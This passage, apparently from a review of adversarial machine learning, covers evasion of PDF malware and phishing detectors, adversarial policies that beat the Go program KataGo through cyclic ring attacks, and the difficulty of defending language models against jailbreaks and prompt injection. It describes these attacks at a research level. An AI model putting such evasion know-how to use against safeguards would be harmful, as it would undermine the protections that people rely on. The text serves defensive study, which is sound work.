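Feature-space training helped all three vulnerable detectors and stopped EvadeML completely on one of them. It left a large gap on the two structural detectors. With 100 test files, the margin of error on 62% or 70% is nine or ten points, much smaller than the gap to 96% or 98%. The choice of features could also matter as much as the training, since reducing PDFRate's numbers to zeros and ones stopped EvadeML without any adversarial training.

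### Conserved features

The last column of the table shows what happened when Tong and colleagues added some knowledge of malware to the attack. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. Examples include the structures that launch a script when someone opens the file. An automatic procedure found eight such features in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the second version of PDFRate. Tong and colleagues then repeated the feature-space training with one extra rule: the attacker must leave every feature in the conserved set $S$ unchanged,

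$$x_i=x_{M,i}\quad\text{for every } i\in S.$$

Training against an attacker restricted by this rule produced stronger detectors than training against an unrestricted one, probably because the unrestricted attacker could delete structures that malware needs. Training on the resulting malicious examples, which could never exist, would have made the detector rely less on those structures.

A defender can't find conserved features just by looking for the strongest statistical signs of malware, because some of those signs are only habits that attackers can easily change, such as leaving out a PDF's author. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Having experts choose the features also gave mixed results. Protecting only the features that involve JavaScript raised SL2013's score to 100%, but Hidost's to only 53%.

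Conserved features alone don't make a good detector. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on every file. But when Tong and colleagues set it to a 4% false positive rate, it still missed 11% of ordinary malicious files.

### Attacks that the detectors had not met

The test on five further attacks may be the most useful part of the study for a defender. Training on EvadeML gave excellent protection against EvadeML but transferred poorly to the other attacks. Most detectors trained this way caught none of the attacks from MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, whereas detectors trained in feature space with conserved features caught all of them.

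Another attack hid the conserved features by rewriting important PDF keywords in an equivalent encoding that PDFRate's feature extractor didn't recognise. A detector that used only those features caught none of the altered files. The detector trained in feature space with conserved features caught 98%, because it also used other evidence. A third attack, which hides malicious code in harmless PDFs, got past the structural detectors on some files. Training can't fix this, because the attack put scripts in places for which these detectors have no feature.

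These results are the strongest support here for the hope that robustness in an abstract space will carry over to real attacks, but they come from one file type and an old collection of malware. One of the further attacks, which hides code in harmless PDFs, was not adaptive because it used no knowledge of the detector. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN only on feature lists, without building the PDFs. The study gives no general rule for converting robust accuracy at some ε into protection against malware. The defence worked best when its designers knew which changes would break the payload, and they established that it worked by attacking it with real files.

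The defence also made detectors perform worse on ordinary files. For some detectors trained in feature space, the chance of scoring a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one fell from above 99.9% to about 99%. The loss was worst at very low false-alarm rates, which a busy filter needs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an office that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would lose 100 of them. Adding conserved features recovered much of the lost performance.

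### What attackers of real filters did

Researchers chose the attacks in all these tests. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of which attacks criminals choose. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or to attackers computing gradients.

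Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they saw simple visual tricks that phishers have known for decades. They attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes in web pages that its developers couldn't have predicted.

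Apruzzese also co-wrote *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which interprets the same data differently. It describes the 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, and treats them as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. The difference is partly about terminology. Under the broad definition of Gilmer and colleagues, any page built to cause a mistake is an adversarial example, however crude. But a page that looks unusual may just have a new design, and its author may never have thought about the detector. The 9,000 pages show that the detector struggled with large, visible differences, but they are much weaker evidence of what the pages' creators intended.

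A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), individually analysed 6,000 phishing pages that detectors based on visual similarity had missed. Many such detectors recognise a brand by its logo and then check whether the web address belongs to that brand. An attacker can defeat them by removing the logo, since the detector then has no brand to check. This can be a large change in pixels, but the victim may still type in a password. The detectors also compare logos with a fixed list, which goes out of date when a company redesigns its logo.

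Apruzzese and colleagues' second case study is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated attempts to probe the system, and every layer mixes machine learning with other methods. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and because the response is delayed, they may not learn which message or action gave them away. Measuring the robust accuracy of the last layer's network would leave out most of what the spammer has to overcome.

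The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past detectors they could query but not inspect. The rules favoured teams that used few queries. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of a general attack algorithm. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so using fewer queries may have taken more time. According to the organisers' account, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, one entry got all ten pages past all seven models by disguising each page's code among ordinary text. Like criminals, the contestants were free to rewrite the page and didn't need to keep the change small.

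### How much access outsiders have

Attackers might avoid gradients simply because they can't access the model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or submit. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, the conditions for a white-box evasion attack. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not access the model.

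The number of permitted queries also differed from what researchers usually assume. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks had needed:

| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
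| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |

The remaining practitioners didn't answer. Most published attacks fall in a range that few organisations use as their limit, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, which is the case for a non-negligible share of the systems in the survey, about 24%.

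The survey measures access that organisations grant to outsiders, so it leaves out stolen models and dishonest employees. It covers AI systems of all kinds, and only 13.7% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity. It also can't count attackers who work on a substitute and submit only one file to the real system. The 4.1% is probably the wrong figure for a filter sold to the public, because any buyer can study their own copy.

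Detectors that watch computer networks for intruders are harder for outsiders to study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on them are impractical, because real attackers have no white-box access, can't easily query the detector, and can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that many detectors change over time, so an attack prepared against last month's version may fail if the operator has since retrained the model. Both papers cite earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for the lack of real gradient attacks, so their agreement on that point isn't independent evidence.

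### When robust training is worth its cost

If attacks on the model are rare, robust training may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple calculation. Let an ordinary model have accuracy $A$, and let a robust one lose $z$ of it. As in Goodfellow's formula, a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then the cheaper choice if

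$$z<\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}.$$

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate, which is only 0.95 percentage points lower. Few robust models are that accurate, and that threshold rests on two assumptions about attacks that favour robustness. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

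The answer changes if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The robust model could then lose almost 48 points and still be worth having. The defended CIFAR10 networks in Bunzel's survey lost 7.6 points on average against ordinary networks of similar design. With equal costs, a loss of that size is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than 8% of inputs, but with the 100-to-1 ratio the threshold falls to about 0.09%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when money from a fraudulent loan disappears abroad. Their advice to most companies therefore depends on low values of $p$, which they chose by judgement rather than from counts of attacks.

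Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases and asked what would have helped. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfake videos to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The researchers recommend a different identity check, such as in-person registration. A classifier that resisted small changes to pixels would have been little help against a convincing video of the right face.

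Raff and colleagues' clearest case for a robust model is the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers extracted a list of trusted text from the product and added pieces of it to malware, which the detector then classified as harmless. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, so the vendor couldn't rely on secrecy. Raff and colleagues also recommend that governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models take robustness seriously.

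### Why gradient attacks seem rare

Gradient attacks can work on real products, so ineffectiveness against deployed systems is at most part of the explanation. Saadatpanah and colleagues got altered songs past YouTube's Content ID by attacking a substitute, and other researchers used a copy of Proofpoint's email filter to evade the original, although the company's other defences limited the damage. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers, but getting a third of messages through would still be very useful to a spammer.

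Another possible explanation, which fits most of the cases best, is that attackers don't need gradients because easier methods still work. Phishers can remove a logo, and Raff and colleagues note that malware authors can get past antivirus software with ready-made "packing" tools, which scramble a program's contents. If so, gradient attacks may stay rare only while these easier methods keep working. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest option against companies that improve only their ordinary security, and automation could make this happen sooner by reducing the effort such attacks take.

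Or attackers may already be using gradients without anyone noticing. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out and call for forensic methods that could identify such attacks. If analysts examined 100 randomly chosen attacks that got past a filter and found no sign of gradients, they could be 95% confident that gradient attacks make up less than about 3% of those that get through, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If they could recognise only half of gradient attacks, the limit would rise to about 6%.

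The phishing data don't support even that calculation, because the 9,000 pages include only ones the detector was uncertain about. They exclude any page that an attack made the detector confidently classify as legitimate. A capable attacker would aim for that result, just as EvadeML favours variants that the classifier scores as more harmless.

An analyst who has the right file may still be unable to tell how the attacker made it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates. It assumes that an attacker who doesn't use gradients would run much the same search but make those choices at random. The two attackers could produce similar files and differ mainly in how many candidates they tried, which the file doesn't show.

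For many decisions, a defender doesn't need to know the method. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a filter's decisions by hand. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages that the filter let through contain no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of what gets through, provided the checkers can recognise an attack.

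## Testing against an opponent that learns: Go

Attackers are easier to study in the board game Go than in phishing. The rules of Go define every move an attacker can make, every game has a winner, and researchers can follow an attacker from its first losses to its final method. Someone who examines a phishing page can seldom tell how its author made it or what else the author tried.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On each turn, a player either places a stone on one of at most 361 points or passes. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures in the standard L∞ ball around a single CIFAR10 picture.

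*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect a Go program to be robust. The attacker has few moves to choose from, and the best programs play far better than people and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. The program also shouldn't have to trade ordinary strength for robustness, as classifiers often do, because perfect play would provide both.

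### KataGo and its search

The main target of this research is KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo learns by playing games against itself (self-play), and its training program adjusts the network to fit the results.

Before each move, KataGo searches ahead. It follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass through these steps is called a visit, so at 4,096 visits KataGo repeats them 4,096 times per move. With no search, it chooses its move directly from the network's move probabilities.

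*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the KataGo of 2022 was about as strong as a top-100 European player when it used no search, and much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, about 64 visits were enough for superhuman play, according to Tseng and colleagues. The gap was still large in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). Shin had said beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

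### Training against a frozen opponent

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent fail. It acts in the same environment as the opponent but doesn't tamper with the opponent's inputs or code. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated such policies in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that competed in pairs. Those robots were less capable than people, so it remained unclear whether a highly skilled opponent would be safe.

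Wang and colleagues gave their attacker what they call gray-box access. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but can't read the network's weights or compute gradients through it. KataGo's network stays the same while the attacker trains. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attack trains a randomly initialised network by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the network learns only from its own side's moves. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both sides. The search can therefore find moves that are poor in general but work against KataGo's likely reply.

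An attacker that started as a random network would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and learn slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory if it still has enemy stones in it. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's areas, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed and won on the count. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the adversary's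 win rate fell to 15%.

Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different and more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which would open up space there. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

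At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary, which used only 600 visits. More search helped KataGo, but far too slowly to be practical. The adversary still won 82% of games against KataGo at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer. Each of these two win rates comes from only 50 games, and the second has a margin of error of about 12 points.

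For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. Large differences appeared in only a few parts of one layer, which suggests a specific fault in how the network processes rings.

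The adversary isn't a good Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. In most games, by contrast, if A beats B and B beats C, A is likely to beat C, and ratings based on ordinary games rely on this.

A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. The expert also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, playing ordinary Go, had needed a two-stone head start himself. People had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the exploit.

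### Robustness as the attacker's training cost

There is no natural ε for a Go program, so Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by what it costs to train a successful attacker. Let π be the defender, with a fixed amount of computing per move. Its training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the least computing that any training method $T$ needs to produce an adversary $\pi_T$ that wins at least a share $1-p$ of games:

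$$C_p(\pi)=\min_T\left\{\operatorname{compute}(T)\;:\;\Pr[\pi_T\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p\right\}.$$

The adversary may use no more compute per move than the defender. Reaching a win rate of $p$ = 0.5 takes at most as much compute as training π, because an identical program wins half its games against π. An attacker who can read the network's weights can copy them and needs no training compute. The measure is therefore informative only when the attacker has to build its own network.

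Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to train an adversary that beats the defender, just as an attack on a classifier gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Dividing by the compute used to train the defender gives a relative figure. Tseng and colleagues measure compute in GPU-days, each equal to one V100, a data-centre processor, running for a day.

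| Defender | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by defender's visits | Attacker's cost in GPU-days | Share of defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | "Gift" | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
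| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | New cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | "Atari" | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% |

The attackers all played with 600 visits, and their costs include the training of any earlier adversary that they started from. (Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's cost. The share in the table is lower because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computing.)

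The paper also proposes a test that doesn't depend on how much compute an attack takes. A program is human-robust if it never loses through a blunder that a competent person would consistently avoid. None of the defended programs passes, because a person facing any of the cyclic attacks shown in the paper could capture the stones inside the ring in time.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way, so that KataGo could learn how such games end. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples.

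By May 2023, the defence worked against the adversary it was based on, which lost all 50 test games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the version from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. One adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse as KataGo searched more.

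In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Another adversary, which makes a larger, longer ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search KataGo needs for superhuman play.

These results leave open whether adversarial training can work in Go, because nearly all of KataGo's training still consisted of ordinary games. The developer wanted to keep the program strong for its users, and adding more attack positions might have slowed its progress.

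### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested more intensive adversarial training. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

KataGo learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat those from earlier rounds. But after the ninth round, training the adversary once more produced a version that won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary in the series used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which would matter little to a human defender. KataGo had learned to handle only the particular rings it had met in training.

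This last adversary had trained against KataGo throughout the series, so Tseng and colleagues also tested an attacker with no such history. They took an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it directly against the final KataGo. It found a new version of the ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits, for about 5% of the defender's training cost. ("Atari" is the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state.)

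For someone deciding whether to train the defence, the shares of 5% and 26% understate how much compute the attacks needed. Most of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went on KataGo's original training, and the nine rounds of defence added only about 6,600. The atari attack therefore used roughly a fifth as much compute as the defence it beat, while the last adversary in the series used slightly more than the defence.

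The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended version from 2022 beat the version after the ninth round in 66% of their games, with each using 4,096 visits. A perfect player would not face this trade-off, but a real training run must divide a limited budget between ordinary games and games against an attacker.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all use convolutional networks, which process a board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might compute whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play.

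The vision transformer was a strong player, though probably a little below the best humans. It beat professionals in two of three games, and the project's page *Vision transformer* rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The original adversary had never played against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

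This is good evidence that convolution alone doesn't cause the weakness, but it doesn't show that transformers can be attacked with little compute. The transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, while the adversary took 2,632 in total. Even adapting the existing adversary took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as much as training the transformer.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better against the known attack than a convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had each network play 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and the mixed one lost 23.9%. However, Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's hand-made positions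 had also looked effective until someone trained a new adversary.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to build a ring or to punish an opponent for building one, so both sides can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. This would explain why such different networks share the weakness, but neither Go paper tests the explanation by training a strong program without self-play.

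All three defences gave some protection, and the project's main page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy. But none held against an attacker that could train against the defended program. The defenders knew every legal move and had a precise description of the attack they wanted to stop, so incomplete rules or a vague threat model can't explain the failures. The evidence comes from one game and mostly from one family of programs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

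### Newer programs and other games

Both Go papers tested versions of KataGo that are now out of date, the latest from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced a much larger network in April 2026, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei's notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes a transformer design that KataGo released that summer. Higher ratings alone don't show that these networks can resist a new adversary. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and according to the site, this may inflate them.

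Results against ordinary opponents can reveal little about robustness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The paper attributes the difference to its search method. Each agent faced only one such opponent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

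### What raised the attacker's cost

The defences failed, but they did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training. The last adversary of the nine-round series won only 59% at the same number of visits, after more than three times as much training compute. Wang and colleagues also needed more compute for each gain in win rate once KataGo had trained on cyclic positions. They think that much more of this training could make an attack impractical.

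Search can be an even stronger defence against some attacks. The atari adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't raise it. Even at a 4% win rate, an attacker who needs only one win has an 87% chance of getting it in 50 games (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), assuming the games are independent. Search gave much less protection against the last adversary of the series, whose win rate fell only from 59% to 42% when KataGo had 16 times as many visits.

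The computing needed to find new attacks also limits the defender. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues argue that finding varied attacks with less computing would let a defender train on many more of them, perhaps enough to cover the whole family. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches for game situations where an agent plays badly, without training an adversary, though a faster search would also help attackers.

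### What a frozen opponent leaves out

KataGo's network stayed fixed while an adversary trained against it. Its developer patched it between studies, but each new adversary could practise on the patched version for as long as it needed. The adversary could lose any number of games without penalty, and nobody was watching for strange play. Facebook's spam detector, by contrast, blocks repeated probing and delays its response.

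The attack also depends on a huge number of queries. An adversary that makes 100 moves in a game, at 600 visits a move, queries KataGo's network about 30,000 times if it is KataGo's turn in about half of the positions searched. Four such games would exceed 100,000 queries, and training takes far more games than that. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only about 17% of practitioners allowed outsiders more than 100,000 queries or set no limit.

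Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences that respond during the attack, for example by updating the defender while the adversary is still learning. A defender can also add protection outside the network. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a small example. With it, KataGo won every game against the adversary the rule was written for, but the next adversary learned to win without getting KataGo to pass early.

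Restricting access to the model doesn't always prevent an attack, since attacks can transfer between Go programs as they do between classifiers. The cyclic adversary itself won only a few games in a hundred against two other programs, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Human players adapted better, and after the attack became public they used it to beat several other leading programs, including Tencent's private program, FineArt.

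## Judging defences when any input is allowed: language models

A language model accepts any text, whereas a defender in Go at least has a complete list of the moves an opponent can make. These models, which run chat assistants, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and write a continuation one token at a time. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making explosives.

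In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping that a model working for someone else will read and follow them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, here meaning models that can use tools, for example to send an email or make a payment.

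### Why there is no ball around a prompt

The bound on image attacks follows from how researchers define an error. If $y(x)$ is the correct label of picture $x$, an attacker who submits $x'$ succeeds when

$$f(x')\neq y(x).$$

Without a limit on $x'$, the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the correct answer "dog" would count as an error. Keeping $x'$ close to $x$ prevents this. A jailbreak succeeds when

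$$H(f(x'))=1,$$

where $H$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The original input $x$ has dropped out of the condition. Working instructions for a bomb are unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no starting point for the attacker to stay near. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this as the reason why jailbreaks have no meaningful bound.

A limit on the number of changed words would be easy to check, but that number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" reverses an instruction, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word. In the classification by Gilmer and colleagues, someone attempting a jailbreak belongs in the bottom row with the phone thief, because they can use any text that works. Someone planting a prompt injection can't change the user's request, but can usually make the planted text as long as they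 like.

Without a bound, researchers also lose a useful check on their experiments. An image attack with no size limit should always succeed, so a defence that survives one has probably been tested badly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that this check doesn't work for language models. Automated attacks often fail even on undefended models with no limit on the prompt, so a failure may be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model.

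### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences has become harder in almost every respect since it moved to language models. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, helped break many of the image defences. The paper first circulated in 2025, and its 2026 conference version has a new title that ends "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

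Defining a successful attack is harder because "harmful" has no formal definition. Even a person may be unable to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Some successful attacks are also worthless, as when a user gets the model to repeat harmful text that the user typed in. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers now also consider attackers who retrain the model. Nobody studied this for image classifiers, since an attacker who can retrain a classifier can just make it inaccurate.

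Strong attacks are harder to find because text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can brighten a pixel. The well-known attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then has to test them. It takes about 256,000 queries to build a 20-token ending for one prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such endings. People still find better attacks by hand, so defenders have no dependable automatic attack to train against. They also can't certify a defence, because there is no bounded set of inputs for a certificate to cover.

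Scoring is harder because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge labels 80 of them harmful. A developer adds an output filter that works much like the judge and blocks the same 80. The judge labels the remaining 20 harmless, so the measured attack success rate is zero while the true rate is 20%.

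As in the bird-or-bicycle contest, a test also has to detect defences that refuse everything. Results on commercial models are hard to reproduce because companies update the models without notice.

### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues answer several objections, including that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Researchers could have kept to a toy version, such as jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. The objection is a fair reply to the charge that the field has gone backwards, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure.

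Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because a classifier has to keep labelling cats and dogs correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that look harmless separately, so it is hard even to define which outputs to forbid.

A stronger objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They also say that poor evaluation may be hiding how much progress there is. That is a weaker claim than the one in their title, because nobody can show there has been no progress without a reliable way to measure it.

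Both position papers argue that researchers should return to smaller problems with clear measurements. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* recommends testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download. This would make results comparable again, which was the Lp ball's appeal, but it would also revive the objection that real attackers don't follow the small problem's rules. Rando and colleagues would have each paper state whether it studies a real security risk or a simplified scientific question, which would at least stop readers from mistaking one for the other.

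Prompt injection defences are easier to judge because a test environment can record whether the agent took a harmful action, such as sending money, so nobody has to judge how harmful a paragraph is. Much of the clearest evidence on defences therefore comes from tests on agents.

### Small perturbations inside the model

One part of this work still uses the perturbation bound, as a training method. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues trained models against small changes to embeddings and then tested them on real text.

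Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a safe answer $y$ (always a short refusal) and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Let $E(x)$ be the prompt's embeddings and $f_\theta$ the probability that the model gives a particular answer. The attacker may move the embedding of each token $i$ by at most ε, and looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta).$$

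The defender then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful answer, both under attack. The last term uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with useful answers $y_u$, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding and gave the attacker ten steps.

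The altered embeddings generally don't belong to any token, so nobody could produce them by typing. They resemble the lists of PDF features that matched no working file. But training on them took only about three seconds per update, compared with about 1,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against real text from GCG.

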